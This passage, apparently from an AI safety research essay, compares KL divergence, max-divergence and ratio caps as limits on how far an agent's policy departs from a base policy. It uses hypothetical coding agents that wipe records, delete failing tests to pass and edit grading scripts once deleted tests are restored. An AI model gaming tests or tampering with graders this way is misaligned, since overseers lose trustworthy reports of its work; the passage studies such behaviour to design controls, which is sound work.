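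KL divergence measures, in bits, the average amount of selection a policy adds, and max-divergence measures the most it adds on any action. The agent that wipes the records adds 19.9 bits on one task in a thousand and almost none on the others, so its average is 0.018 bits. A policy with a low KL divergence can therefore still select very strongly on a few tasks.

### Limits on harm and claims about aims

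Calling a policy mild is partly a claim about what it is pursuing and how far it would go, and we can't determine either from its probabilities on familiar tasks. Suppose two coding agents each delete a failing test 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the base policy. One does it to get a passing score, while the other picked up the habit from examples in which engineers removed obsolete tests. If the two behave identically on every task the developer measures, they will have the same measured divergence from the base policy, whichever type of divergence the developer uses.

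Suppose the developer starts restoring deleted tests before grading. The agent pursuing a passing score may start editing the grading script, while the other may keep deleting tests. To find out which agent they have, the developer needs to test it in situations like this one, where its old way of scoring well no longer works.

A ratio cap is valuable because the developer doesn't have to know in advance how either agent will behave. If the cap of 10 also holds in the new situation, and the base policy edits the grading script in one of every 10,000 tasks, neither agent can edit it in more than one of every 1,000.
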